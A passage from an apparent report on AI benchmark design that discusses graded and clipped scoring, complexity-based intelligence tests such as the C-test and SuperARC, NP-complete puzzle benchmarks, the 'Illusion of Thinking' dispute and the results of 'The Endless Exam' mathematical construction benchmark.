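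Setting six pass marks on one task is roughly like having six items of increasing difficulty, except that all six are scored from the same run. A continuous score is the limit of adding more and more pass marks. A new version of a benchmark can do more than extra pass marks can, because it usually adds new tasks as well.

### A graded score

Let J be the quantity a task measures, J_base a weak baseline result, and J_ref the reference result. On ALE-Bench, the baseline is a contestant at the bottom quartile and the reference is the median contestant. Dong and colleagues derive their score from two requirements.

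The score should not depend on the unit, so that seconds and minutes give the same answer. It can then depend only on the ratio x = J/J_base. Credit should also add up when improvements are combined: if one change multiplies the result by x and another multiplies it by y, together they should earn f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Choosing the multiple that gives the reference a score of 1 leads to

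score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

With a baseline of 100, a reference of 200 and a result of 800, the score is log 8 / log 2 = 3, because the result is three doublings above the baseline and the reference is one. The table compares this score with other ways of scoring the same task. The linear score is the result's distance from the baseline divided by the reference's distance from the baseline.

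| Result | Pass/fail | Linear score | Log-ratio score | Log-ratio clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 800 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3,200 | 1 | 31 | 5 | 3 |

The formula also works when lower values are better. If the baseline takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 50, a program that takes 12.5 seconds scores 3. Invalid work and results worse than the baseline score zero, and the benchmark score is the average of the task scores.

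With a linear score, a few tasks can dominate this average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks account for 79% of the total linear score, compared with 11% of the total log-ratio score.

The second requirement is reasonable for speeds and route lengths, but it is a choice. It counts every doubling equally, although some doublings may take far more skill than others, as with METR's time horizons.

### Why the score stops at 3

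Even with logarithms, one task can dominate the average if its reference barely beats its baseline. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tests how much agents can speed up real software, compared with a human expert. On one task, the expert's version was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. An agent that doubled the speed would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693. Dong and colleagues calculate that this task would account for a third of the total score.

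Dong and colleagues therefore *clip* the score, counting anything above 3 as 3. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, no single task can add more than 0.075 to the average. The limit of 3 is a convention, and they say its exact value hardly matters on ALE-Bench, where only 4% of runs reach it. They also say the tiers stay the same without a limit. Their results for the earlier models disagree slightly with this, since those models form two tiers under the clipped score and one under the unclipped score.

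Clipping scores at 3 brings back a ceiling. In the example, results of 800 and 3,200 both score 3, and models that reach the clip on every task are tied. Dong and colleagues recommend a stronger reference when this happens often. Replacing 200 with 800 would raise the clipping point from 800 to 51,200. The best model's result could serve as the new reference, so nobody would have to write or solve a harder task. But a result of 800, which used to score 3, would now score 1, so testers need to record the date of each reference and keep the raw results if they want to compare old scores with new ones.

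A task can also have a ceiling that changing the reference does not remove. Every delivery problem has a shortest route, even if nobody knows what it is. If the best possible result in the example were 420, a perfect program would score 2.07, and one that reached 400 would already score 2. Only tasks whose results can keep growing, such as some mathematical constructions, have no such ceiling.

### Where graded credit did not help

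The advantage of graded credit on ALE-Bench did not carry over to every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with the graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 40 | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 154 | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 430 | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science competitions) | 74 | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
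| METR's tasks | 210 | 3.7% | 3 | not available |

Few runs on METR's tasks beat the human reference, and the published results give no credit above it, so they contain no margin above the reference to measure. Giving partial credit below the reference did not change the number of tiers. On MLE-bench, medals already separated the top models well. A few extreme results made the graded score noisier, and a version of the saturation index, on which 1 means a tie, rose from 0.10 to 0.73.

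The averaging method can also undo the benefit. SWE-fficiency's official score divides the agent's speedup by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean over all tasks, which gives great weight to the worst results. Suppose an agent is twice as fast as the expert on one task and submits a broken patch on another, where the expert achieved a 50-fold speedup. Its ratios are 2 and 0.02, and their harmonic mean is 0.04. Ma and colleagues chose a ratio to leave room for progress beyond human experts, but their official score put all seven models in one tier, whereas pass/fail scoring separated them into four.

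The choice of error measure can change a ranking too. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), agents write programs for engineering simulations. Grading the same programs by their largest error instead of a typical one swaps the ranks of GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Many tasks yield no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in the tests of only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. They found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified, and 20 from τ²-bench. OSWorld-Verified tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and τ²-bench is another agent benchmark. Because the samples are small, up to 10 or 15% of the tasks in those three benchmarks could still have one.

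Some pass/fail tests measure a quantity that can reveal large differences between models. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a database query. The test measures the running time, checks it against a limit and then discards it. Dong and colleagues changed the tests for 13 such tasks to print the measured quantity, and ran four models three times on each task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail scoring. On a task about investment portfolios, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9, compared with 1.3 for the other two.

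These differences did not produce a firm overall ranking, probably because three attempts per task were too few. The quantities separated Claude Opus 5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when Dong and colleagues counted only passing runs.

Testers can still measure the cost of an ordinary bug repair. Six of the agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench differed 7.3-fold in the amount of text they processed and generated per run. Dong and colleagues report cost separately because a combined score would mostly rank models by price. When models run in the same software, cost differences mainly reflect what the developer charges and how much the model writes, so a cheaper pass is weak evidence of greater ability.

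## Tests built on computational complexity

Most of the scales so far base an item's difficulty on somebody's results, such as a norm group's answers, a programmer's working time or the failures of other AI models, so they cannot rate an item that nobody has solved. Since the 1990s, a few researchers have tried to calculate difficulty from the item itself, using the theory of computation. If this worked, a computer could produce items beyond anyone's ability, and testers would know in advance how hard each one was.

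### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A sequence of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long, irregular sequence of zeros and ones has high complexity because no program that produces it is much shorter than the sequence itself.

No method can compute K for every sequence. To prove that a program is the shortest, someone would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop. K also ignores running time, so a short program that needs a billion years still counts as simple. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version, Kt, that adds the time:

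Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps it runs)

This sum describes the work of a solver who knows nothing about the sequence and tries every possible program, giving the short ones more time. Such a solver finds a program of l bits that runs for t steps after at most about 2^l × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t. For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, the sum is about 30 bits, so the search takes at most about a billion steps. Each additional bit of difficulty represents a doubling of work, regardless of who has taken the test.

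### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt in 1998 to build the C-test, in which people continue series of letters as they do in many IQ tests. The C stands for comprehension. A computer generated the series with programs in a very simple language and searched through all short programs to find the simplest one for each series, which set its difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three examples:

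| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The second series interleaves two others, one running backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one skipping every other letter (a, c, e, g).

The tester only has to run the program a little longer to get the answer key. The test-taker has to infer the rule from the letters, which is much harder, so the tester does not need to be as clever as the test-taker.

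A series can always continue in more than one way. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. The C-test accepts a series only if no rule of similar complexity continues it differently. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails this requirement. The next letter is c if each letter appears once more than the one before, but d if every letter after the first appears twice. Showing more letters usually removes the ambiguity.

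When people took the test, they solved fewer items as the complexity rose, and those with higher scores also tended to do better on an ordinary IQ test. Hernández-Orallo (2014) adds in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that hardly anyone solved items of difficulty 8 or above. He probably numbered the levels differently there, since the series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and most adults could continue it.

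A person's score is the sum of their success rates at each difficulty level. Someone who solves everything up to level 20 gets twice the score of someone who solves everything up to level 10, and the tester can raise the maximum by adding levels. The tester can also give harder levels more weight.

Bostrom's objection to IQ items, that a program might solve them without any wider ability, also applies to the C-test. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a fairly simple program that regularly scored close to the human average on various IQ tests. Because the C-test's items closely resemble IQ items, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that it measures at most a part of intelligence.

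### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), described the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far produced a usable test. They also passed on the criticism that it is static, because the test-taker's actions change nothing. Their own definition, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), covers every task in which an agent acts and receives rewards. An agent here is anything that acts, including a person. In one example, the agent repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins when it is right. Legg and Hutter call such a task an *environment* and define the agent's universal intelligence as

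Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Simple environments get more weight because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as people do when they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

The score Υ cannot exceed 1, because the rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, and so do the weights of all the environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience.

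Most of the score also comes from trivial tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments, with complexities up to 4 bits, carry about 95% of the weight. If each further bit halves the remaining weight, environments above 20 bits together carry less than a millionth of the total. An agent that masters everything up to 1,000 bits would then outscore one that masters everything up to 20 bits by less than a millionth of the maximum score.

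The share of the total weight above a given complexity depends on how the programs are encoded. Each longer program gets less weight, but there are more of them. By the formula in Hernández-Orallo's note, if programs consist of four-bit characters, the combined weight of all programs of a given length falls by only about 6% with each extra character. The weights still have a finite total under any encoding, so the share above a given complexity shrinks towards zero as the complexity rises. The scores of very strong agents are therefore squeezed together near the maximum, as they are when a test is scored by percent correct.

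Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence penalises narrow ability. They argue that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, would score lower than a basic program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats them. They call universal intelligence a definition rather than a practical test, because nobody can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, or try an agent in infinitely many environments.

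### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn this definition into a test for any agent, from an insect to a superintelligence. They use a version of Kt for environments and adapt the difficulty to the agent:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time limit to one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment at that level that the agent has not met before. If there are none left, raise the level by 1.
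3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward r, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply the complexity level by 1 + r/2 and the time limit by 1.5.
5. Go back to step 2. Whenever the tester stops, the score is the average of all the values of r so far.

A full reward raises the level by half, and a full penalty halves it. Because the drop is proportional to the penalty, an agent cannot return to easy environments by deliberately failing very slightly. The environments must also be *balanced*, so that random actions earn 0 on average, and the agent must always be able to influence its rewards. A longer test averages over more environments and gives the agent more time to learn each one.

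The microsecond start allows for very fast machines but makes the test awkward for people. In one hour, the tester would get through 52 environments, and the first 35 would each last less than a second. A person would score about 0 on all 35, and those scores would count towards the average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time.

Their score has a ceiling too, because an average reward cannot exceed 1. The complexity level has no maximum, but they report it only as extra information. They expect the level to rise without limit in an endless test, even for an agent that acts at random, because no environment is used twice and the simple ones run out.

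### Twenty people against a simple program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version on 20 students and staff of a university department. They fixed the difficulty in advance instead of adapting it. Each person moved between coloured squares on a screen, with 3 squares in the first environment and 9 in the last. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, moved in repeating patterns and gave out rewards and penalties. The participants had to work out which was which, predict Good's movements and stay close to it. The seven environments allowed 350 moves in all.

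The researchers gave the same environments to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and the people earned 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample was small, but the published statistics are consistent with a human lead of at most about 0.05.

Q-learning and the people both did worse in more complex environments, with correlations between complexity and reward of −0.44 and −0.26 respectively. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the pattern of Good's moves with an ordinary compression program. Their measure therefore partly reflected difficulty, even though the test failed to separate people from a program that the test's designers did not consider very intelligent.

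The comparison favoured Q-learning in some ways, because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings on similar environments and kept the best, while the people received only brief instructions. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not think this explained the result. They concluded that the test was probably not general enough, mainly because of the choice of environments. Environments drawn mostly from the simplest programs leave little room for rich interaction, dealing with others or building on earlier knowledge, all of which people do well. They were unsure whether harder environments of the same kind would help, because people already found some of the patterns very difficult.

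### SuperARC

A team led by Hector Zenil at King's College London returned to sequences with SuperARC, a proposed test for superintelligence. According to the college's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), SuperARC defines intelligence as the ability to compress data repeatedly, so that deeper patterns appear. A model has to find short programs that reproduce a sequence and predict how it continues. Zenil's team argues that this avoids human-centred questions and makes it harder for models to succeed by memorising answers.

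Zenil's team tested language models from most of the leading developers. The models generally failed to find a rule for the sequence and gave a program that just printed it. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The team saw no clear progress towards general intelligence or superintelligence, and recommended combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, the approach it works on.

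Hernández-Orallo, whose own work competes with SuperARC, objects that it uses a fixed list of mostly binary sequences, does not rule out rival continuations, and treats the knowledge that people share as contamination. He is not surprised that models responded to these sequences by printing them. Printing can even be the correct answer for short sequences, because in an ordinary programming language hardly any program that produces the digits 10110100 is shorter than one that prints them.

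The broader conclusion also looks less plausible now, because language models have since helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. If a test showed no progress in the years before this, it was probably measuring something other than the ability to solve such problems.

### Difficulty measured with a language model

Hernández-Orallo's new version of the C-test, C-test ONE, uses shared human knowledge. The rules are English phrases, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each atomic element", which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O. A small language model, usually Qwen3-14B, replaces the simple programming language. The length of a rule in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to its wording, given the visible part of the series. A phrase with a probability of one in 1,000 is about 10 bits long. The running time is the amount of text the model generates while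 working out the continuation.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented 151 rules and ran each one several times to check that it gave consistent results. It then looked for other rules that fit the same terms, and the program showed more terms of the series until no rival of similar complexity remained. Finally, Qwen3-14B had to continue the series correctly with the help of a hint, and the complexity of the simplest hint that worked set the difficulty. Only 51 items passed every stage.

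Twelve AI models then had to give the next five terms of each series. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The correlation was −0.68 with a cruder measure of difficulty, based on how low a probability Qwen3-14B assigned to the visible terms. Leaving out running time, which Levin had added, gave −0.78, so it made almost no difference here. The models' abilities also correlated with the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 0.76 for the ten models with scores on both.

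A model's ability is the difficulty at which it solves half the items. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, this was about 160 bits, and its fitted solve rate fell below one-third at 190 bits. The hardest item was rated at 380 bits. A much weaker model had therefore helped produce items that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly could not solve, and their answers were already known. These items were sparse, however, so they would not yet rank much stronger models precisely.

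The bits are also hard to take literally. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, had an ability of about 110 bits. If each bit doubles the work, GPT-5.6 Sol can handle searches about a quadrillion times as long as GPT-5-nano can. But neither model searches blindly through phrases, so the figure describes a hypothetical solver that does, and is a poor measure of how much better GPT-5.6 Sol is.

### Can anyone find the shortest program?

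Adding the running time makes Kt computable in principle, because only finitely many programs can beat a known one. In practice, the search soon takes too long. At a billion steps a second, a search takes about 18 minutes for 40 bits, 37 years for 60 bits and 38 million years for 80 bits. The original C-test could search exhaustively because its series were simple. For harder items, testers must use the shortest program they can find, which gives only an upper limit on the complexity.

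The result also depends on the language in which the programs are written. Switching languages changes the complexity of any sequence by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This constant matters little for very long sequences, but if the translator takes 500 bits, the bound can't establish whether a series of complexity 14 is harder than one of complexity 9. C-test ONE has a similar weakness, because its results depend on the language model used. It puts GPT-5.6 Sol's ability at about 160 bits with Qwen3-14B, 152 with a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, and 239 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the hardest item that could be certified with Qwen3-8B was rated at 190 bits.

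Qwen3-8B certified only 32 items because it often could not carry out a complicated rule even with a hint. The rules that the reference model can follow therefore set the test's ceiling. This ceiling is much higher than it would be if the model had to discover the rules itself. A better model would raise the ceiling but would also change the ratings of the old items.

### Is a complex item a hard one?

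An environment can be highly complex and still be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one that is full of intricate relationships but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe another whose complicated part appears only after a particular series of actions that almost no agent would try. They conclude that low complexity guarantees an easy environment but high complexity does not guarantee a hard one. A task with a short description can also be very difficult. The rules of Go are simpler than those of chess, but the game is hard to play well.

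Hernández-Orallo proposed measuring the complexity of the simplest good strategy rather than that of the environment. For letter series, the two are the same because the rule that produces the series is also the solution. For Go, the tester would need to know the shortest program that plays well, which is much harder to determine than the length of the rules.

Even then, a test-taker may need only part of the solution. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that a program restricted to simple arithmetic and geometric series would solve aaaaaaa but not aacaeag, and could still score well if a test contained many series like the first. The correlations with IQ and the Epoch index are evidence that complexity tracks ability within the range where people or current models succeed. There is no such evidence at 380 bits, where an item may be hard because it arbitrarily combines several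 obscure facts.

A very strong test-taker might also find a simpler rule that the tester missed and continue the series differently. The tester would then mark the better answer wrong. Checking for competing rules reduces this risk, but the check is only as good as the model used to find them. Mathematical problems that a tester can make larger avoid the risk when a program can verify the answer directly, because it doesn't matter how the test-taker found it.

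## The Endless Exam: problems that grow and can be checked

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. For example, it takes some trial and error to find numbers among 17, 29, 38, 46, 57, 71, 83 and 94 that add up to exactly 195, because eight numbers form 255 different groups. But anyone who can add can confirm that 17, 38, 57 and 83 are an answer.

Mathematicians call this puzzle *subset sum*. With 100 numbers there are about 10^30 groups, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking a proposed answer takes fewer than 100 additions. A tester can therefore mark answers from a far stronger test-taker without understanding how the test-taker found them. The tester can also know that the puzzle has a solution without solving it, because a program can pick a secret group of numbers first and then announce their total.

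This works only for puzzles that have a solution. If no group adds up to the total, nobody knows a quick, general way to prove it.

*NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Subset sum is *NP-complete*, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

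### A generator of hard puzzles

*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns 25 NP-complete problems into a benchmark called NPPC. Besides subset sum, it includes planning a short round trip through many cities, packing objects into bins, and colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match. One program generates puzzles of any size, each with at least one solution, and another checks the answers. Models can't memorise the answers because the puzzles are new each time.

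Each problem has ten levels of difficulty. The researchers gave ten models 90 puzzles per level in twelve of the problems, and nearly all scores at level 10 were around 10% or lower. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved more than half of the level 10 puzzles in one problem, where the task is to fit many strings of letters into one short string.

The low scores at level 10 mostly reflect where the researchers set the top of the scale. Experts first chose the sizes of the puzzles, and the researchers then used language models' results to calibrate the levels, so that models solve over 90% of puzzles at level 1 and under 10% at level 10. Yang and colleagues say that this calibration does not influence how the program generates puzzles, but it does determine which puzzles count as level 10. The researchers also found no common measure of difficulty for the different problems, so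 level 7 in packing may be much harder than level 7 in colouring.

The models had no tools, although anyone facing such puzzles at work would use a computer. Existing programs solve many practical NP-complete problems with thousands or even millions of variables, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases and many large puzzles are easy. For example, if all 100 numbers in a subset-sum puzzle are below 100, their total is below 10,000. A program can add the numbers one at a time and list the totals it can reach, which takes at most about a million steps. The puzzle becomes hard only if the numbers are also long, around 30 digits each.

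If models could use tools and all knew the best solving program, they would probably tie. Each would solve problems up to the largest size the program can handle and fail on larger ones, until one found a better method.

### Puzzles that only get longer

A dispute in 2025 showed how easily testers can mistake a longer puzzle for a harder one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move all the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Three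 disks take 7 moves, and ten take 1,023.

The models did well with a few disks, but their success rate fell almost to zero at around eight. Near that point they also started to reason less, although they were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that the models' problem-solving does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

But success can collapse like this without any sudden loss of ability. The table shows what happens if a model has the same small chance of a mistake on every move.

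| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes at 99% accuracy per move | Chance of no mistakes at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so the chance stays high for a while and then falls sharply, even though no single move has become harder.

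Lawsen (2025) made a similar argument in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, and added that models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose. When Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

Lawsen also found an error in another puzzle, River Crossing. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had tested such cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

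In a revised version, the Apple researchers removed these cases and all towers of more than 12 disks but kept their main conclusion. They point out that with eight disks, the first mistake usually came around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of room to write their answers. Giving the models the algorithm in advance didn't help.

Later experiments support parts of both positions. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk solution and found that accuracy fell with length much as expected from small random errors. But a constant error rate can't explain all the results. In one of the Apple tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues let a model make one move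 at a time and see the disks after each, and this did not delay the collapse.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the work into single moves, had models vote on each one, and completed more than a million steps, enough to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. Organising the work this way made the system far more reliable than a single model, but required no new idea about the puzzle.

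River Crossing provides the clearest evidence that larger puzzles are not necessarily harder. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. The model reliably brought 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. With four seats, one pair can take each of the other pairs across in turn, repeating the same round trip until everyone is over, for a total of 197 crossings. With three seats, few crossings are safe, and the solver has to find the right ones.

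Even a puzzle's notation affects how hard it is for a model. *LEAD* (2026) found that o4-mini's errors in the Tower of Hanoi were mostly wrong moves, whereas its errors in a puzzle with rows of checkers were mostly mistakes in updating the board. Models have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, so numbering the checkers might remove much of the difficulty.

### Fourteen kinds of construction

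*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) uses problems in which one valid answer can be better than another, unlike the puzzles so far, where an answer is either right or wrong. A model has to build a mathematical object that obeys certain rules and is as large, or as efficient, as possible. The exam has 14 families of such problems and 69 *instances*, meaning problems with particular sizes filled in. As far as Zhang knows, nobody has found the best possible answer to any of the 69.

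One instance is like designing an airline network. It should have as many airports as possible, but each airport may have direct routes to at most four others, and no journey may take more than five flights. A program can check a proposed network by counting the routes and finding the shortest journeys. GPT-6 Astra, without tools, built a network of 203 airports. The largest published one has 364. The score is the result divided by the reference:

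score = 203 / 364 = 0.558

For tasks where smaller is better, such as multiplying matrices with as few multiplications as possible, the score is the reference divided by the result. Invalid answers score 0. The overall score is 100 times the average over the 69 instances, so a model that matched every reference would get 100. The score on an instance can exceed 1, unlike the clipped scores that Dong and colleagues recommend for agent benchmarks.

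Some references are more demanding than others. For 30 instances, the reference is the best published result. For the other 39, it is a baseline that Zhang produced with standard constructions and short computer searches, and better results already exist for some of these instances.

Another family, *cap sets*, appears in the card game Set. The task is to collect as many strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2 as possible, all of the same length. The collection may not contain three different strings whose digits, in each position, are either all the same or all different. For strings of length 6, mathematicians have proved that the maximum is 112.

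In an additional experiment on larger problems, Astra received the same task for length 12. It took a collection of 112 strings of length 6 and joined each string to every string in the collection, including itself, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 strings of length 12. The best published collection has 12,928, so Astra scored 0.97. The proven upper bound is 50,571, almost four times the published record, and nobody knows how much of the gap a better construction could close.

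The joining trick also makes checking easier. If three of the long strings broke the rule, their first halves or their second halves would break it too, unless those halves were identical, so the program needs to check only the 112 short strings. In another family, a small model described a code with more than a trillion words in this way, and the program determined its exact size without listing the words.

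Zhang uses two *verifiers*, programs that check the rules and compute the result separately. They agreed on every answer the first one accepted. This protects well against crediting invalid constructions, but the two programs share the code that reads answers and expands short descriptions, so an error there could affect both. The second verifier checks only answers the first has accepted, so it doesn't protect against wrong rejections. In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a valid code as lists of numbers instead of strings of digits and got 0.

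### Results with and without tools

Each model answered each of the 69 instances once. Without tools, a model could write at most 128,000 *tokens* (pieces of words or numbers), including its reasoning. With tools, three models could search the web and run programs for two hours. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons.

| Model | Tools | Overall score | Average on the 30 published records | Average on the 39 baselines | Valid answers out of 69 |
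|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, high effort | no | 7.6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | no | 34.9 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high effort | no | 43.7 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | no | 69.8 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, medium effort | no | 71.9 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | no | 91.9 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 69 |
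| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | yes | 119.4 | 0.96 | 1.37 | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | yes | 143.2 | 0.998 | 1.76 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | yes | 180.1 | 0.985 | 2.43 | 69 |

No model beat any of the 30 published records. With tools, Astra matched 29, and Luna and Opus 5.5 matched 23 each. Without tools, the models' scores differed widely, though all would have scored zero if passing required beating a record.

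Claude Fable 5.1 scored 28 points lower when it reasoned more. At high effort, it used up the 128,000 tokens before producing a construction in 32 of its 69 answers, and each scored 0. Its valid answers averaged about 0.84 at both settings, so the whole drop came from missing answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the tasks it finished at high effort may have been easier. But someone who saw only the overall scores might think that extra reasoning had made Fable's constructions worse.

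Luck can also affect the results, because each instance is attempted only once. When Astra tried the airline problem again in the experiment on larger problems, it built a network of 192 airports instead of 203. Zhang's confidence intervals reflect the choice of instances, not this variation between attempts.

### Looked up or worked out?

The results with tools have a suspicious pattern. On the seven network problems, Astra's average rose from 0.75 to exactly 1, so it matched every record and improved on none. Its scores on the three colouring problems and the six Latin square problems also rose to exactly 1. A model would get exactly these scores if it found the published constructions online, whereas one that worked out its own would probably fall slightly short in some cases and occasionally do better.

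The rules allowed models to look up and adapt published work, and the prompts did not mention the records. Zhang does not report how many of the matches came from lookup. A test in which models could run programs but not search the web would help answer this, although a model may still reproduce constructions from its training data.

Models can also score above 1 on the 39 baselines by looking up published results. In one coding problem, Zhang's baseline multiplies several smaller codes together, one of which has 107 words. Astra and Opus 5.5 each replaced that code with a published one of 108 words, which raised their score to 108/107, or 1.009.

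Using the literature well is a research skill, and copying is only its simplest form. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI results lie on a spectrum, from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques in ways that can count as research. Astra's cap set of length 12 lies in between, because it combined a known collection with a standard trick. The exam gives an object the same score however it was found, which is also why a weaker tester can mark the exam.

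### What an uncapped average rewards

Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 37 points with tools, but most of that lead comes from one instance. The task is to collect 64-digit strings, again of 0, 1 and 2, so that any three of them have at least one position where all three digits differ. The baseline has 19,683 strings. Astra found 177,147 (9 times as many), and Opus 5.5 found 531,441 (27 times as many). This answer supplies 39 of Opus 5.5's 180 points.

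| Instances counted | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 180 | 143 |
| Without the 64-digit code | 143 | 132 |
| Also without the ten triangle problems | 117.0 | 117.9 |

In the triangle problems, the model places points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Excluding these problems and the 64-digit code reverses the order of the two models, though the difference is negligible.

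The large scores come partly from a weak baseline and partly from the way codes grow. Models can describe such a code by a table of digits, and each additional independent row triples the number of strings. Zhang's baseline corresponds to 9 rows, Astra's code to 11 and Opus's to 12, and with that one extra row Opus scored about 26 points more than Astra. Gains are much smaller on the exam's problem of multiplying two 5 × 5 matrices, where the best published method takes 93 multiplications. A model that managed with 92 would set a new record and gain 0.016 points.

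Within a single problem, the uncapped ratio works as intended. In one of the colouring problems, mathematicians extended a result from 5,041 numbers to 5,286 and later to 5,362, advances that score 1.049 and 1.064 against the oldest result. Averaging ratios across families causes trouble, because a ratio of 27 in one family counts as an improvement hundreds of times larger than a record in another.

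Zhang also reports a measure that reduces this problem. It is the share of the distance between the reference and the proven bound that a model has covered, in logarithms:

gap closed = ln(result / reference) / ln(bound / reference)

On this scale, Opus's 27-fold improvement closes about 20% of the gap for that problem. With tools, Opus averages 7.5%, Astra 6.3% and Luna 4.7% across the 64 instances with proven bounds. But the best possible construction may lie well below the proven bound, in which case no model could reach 100%.

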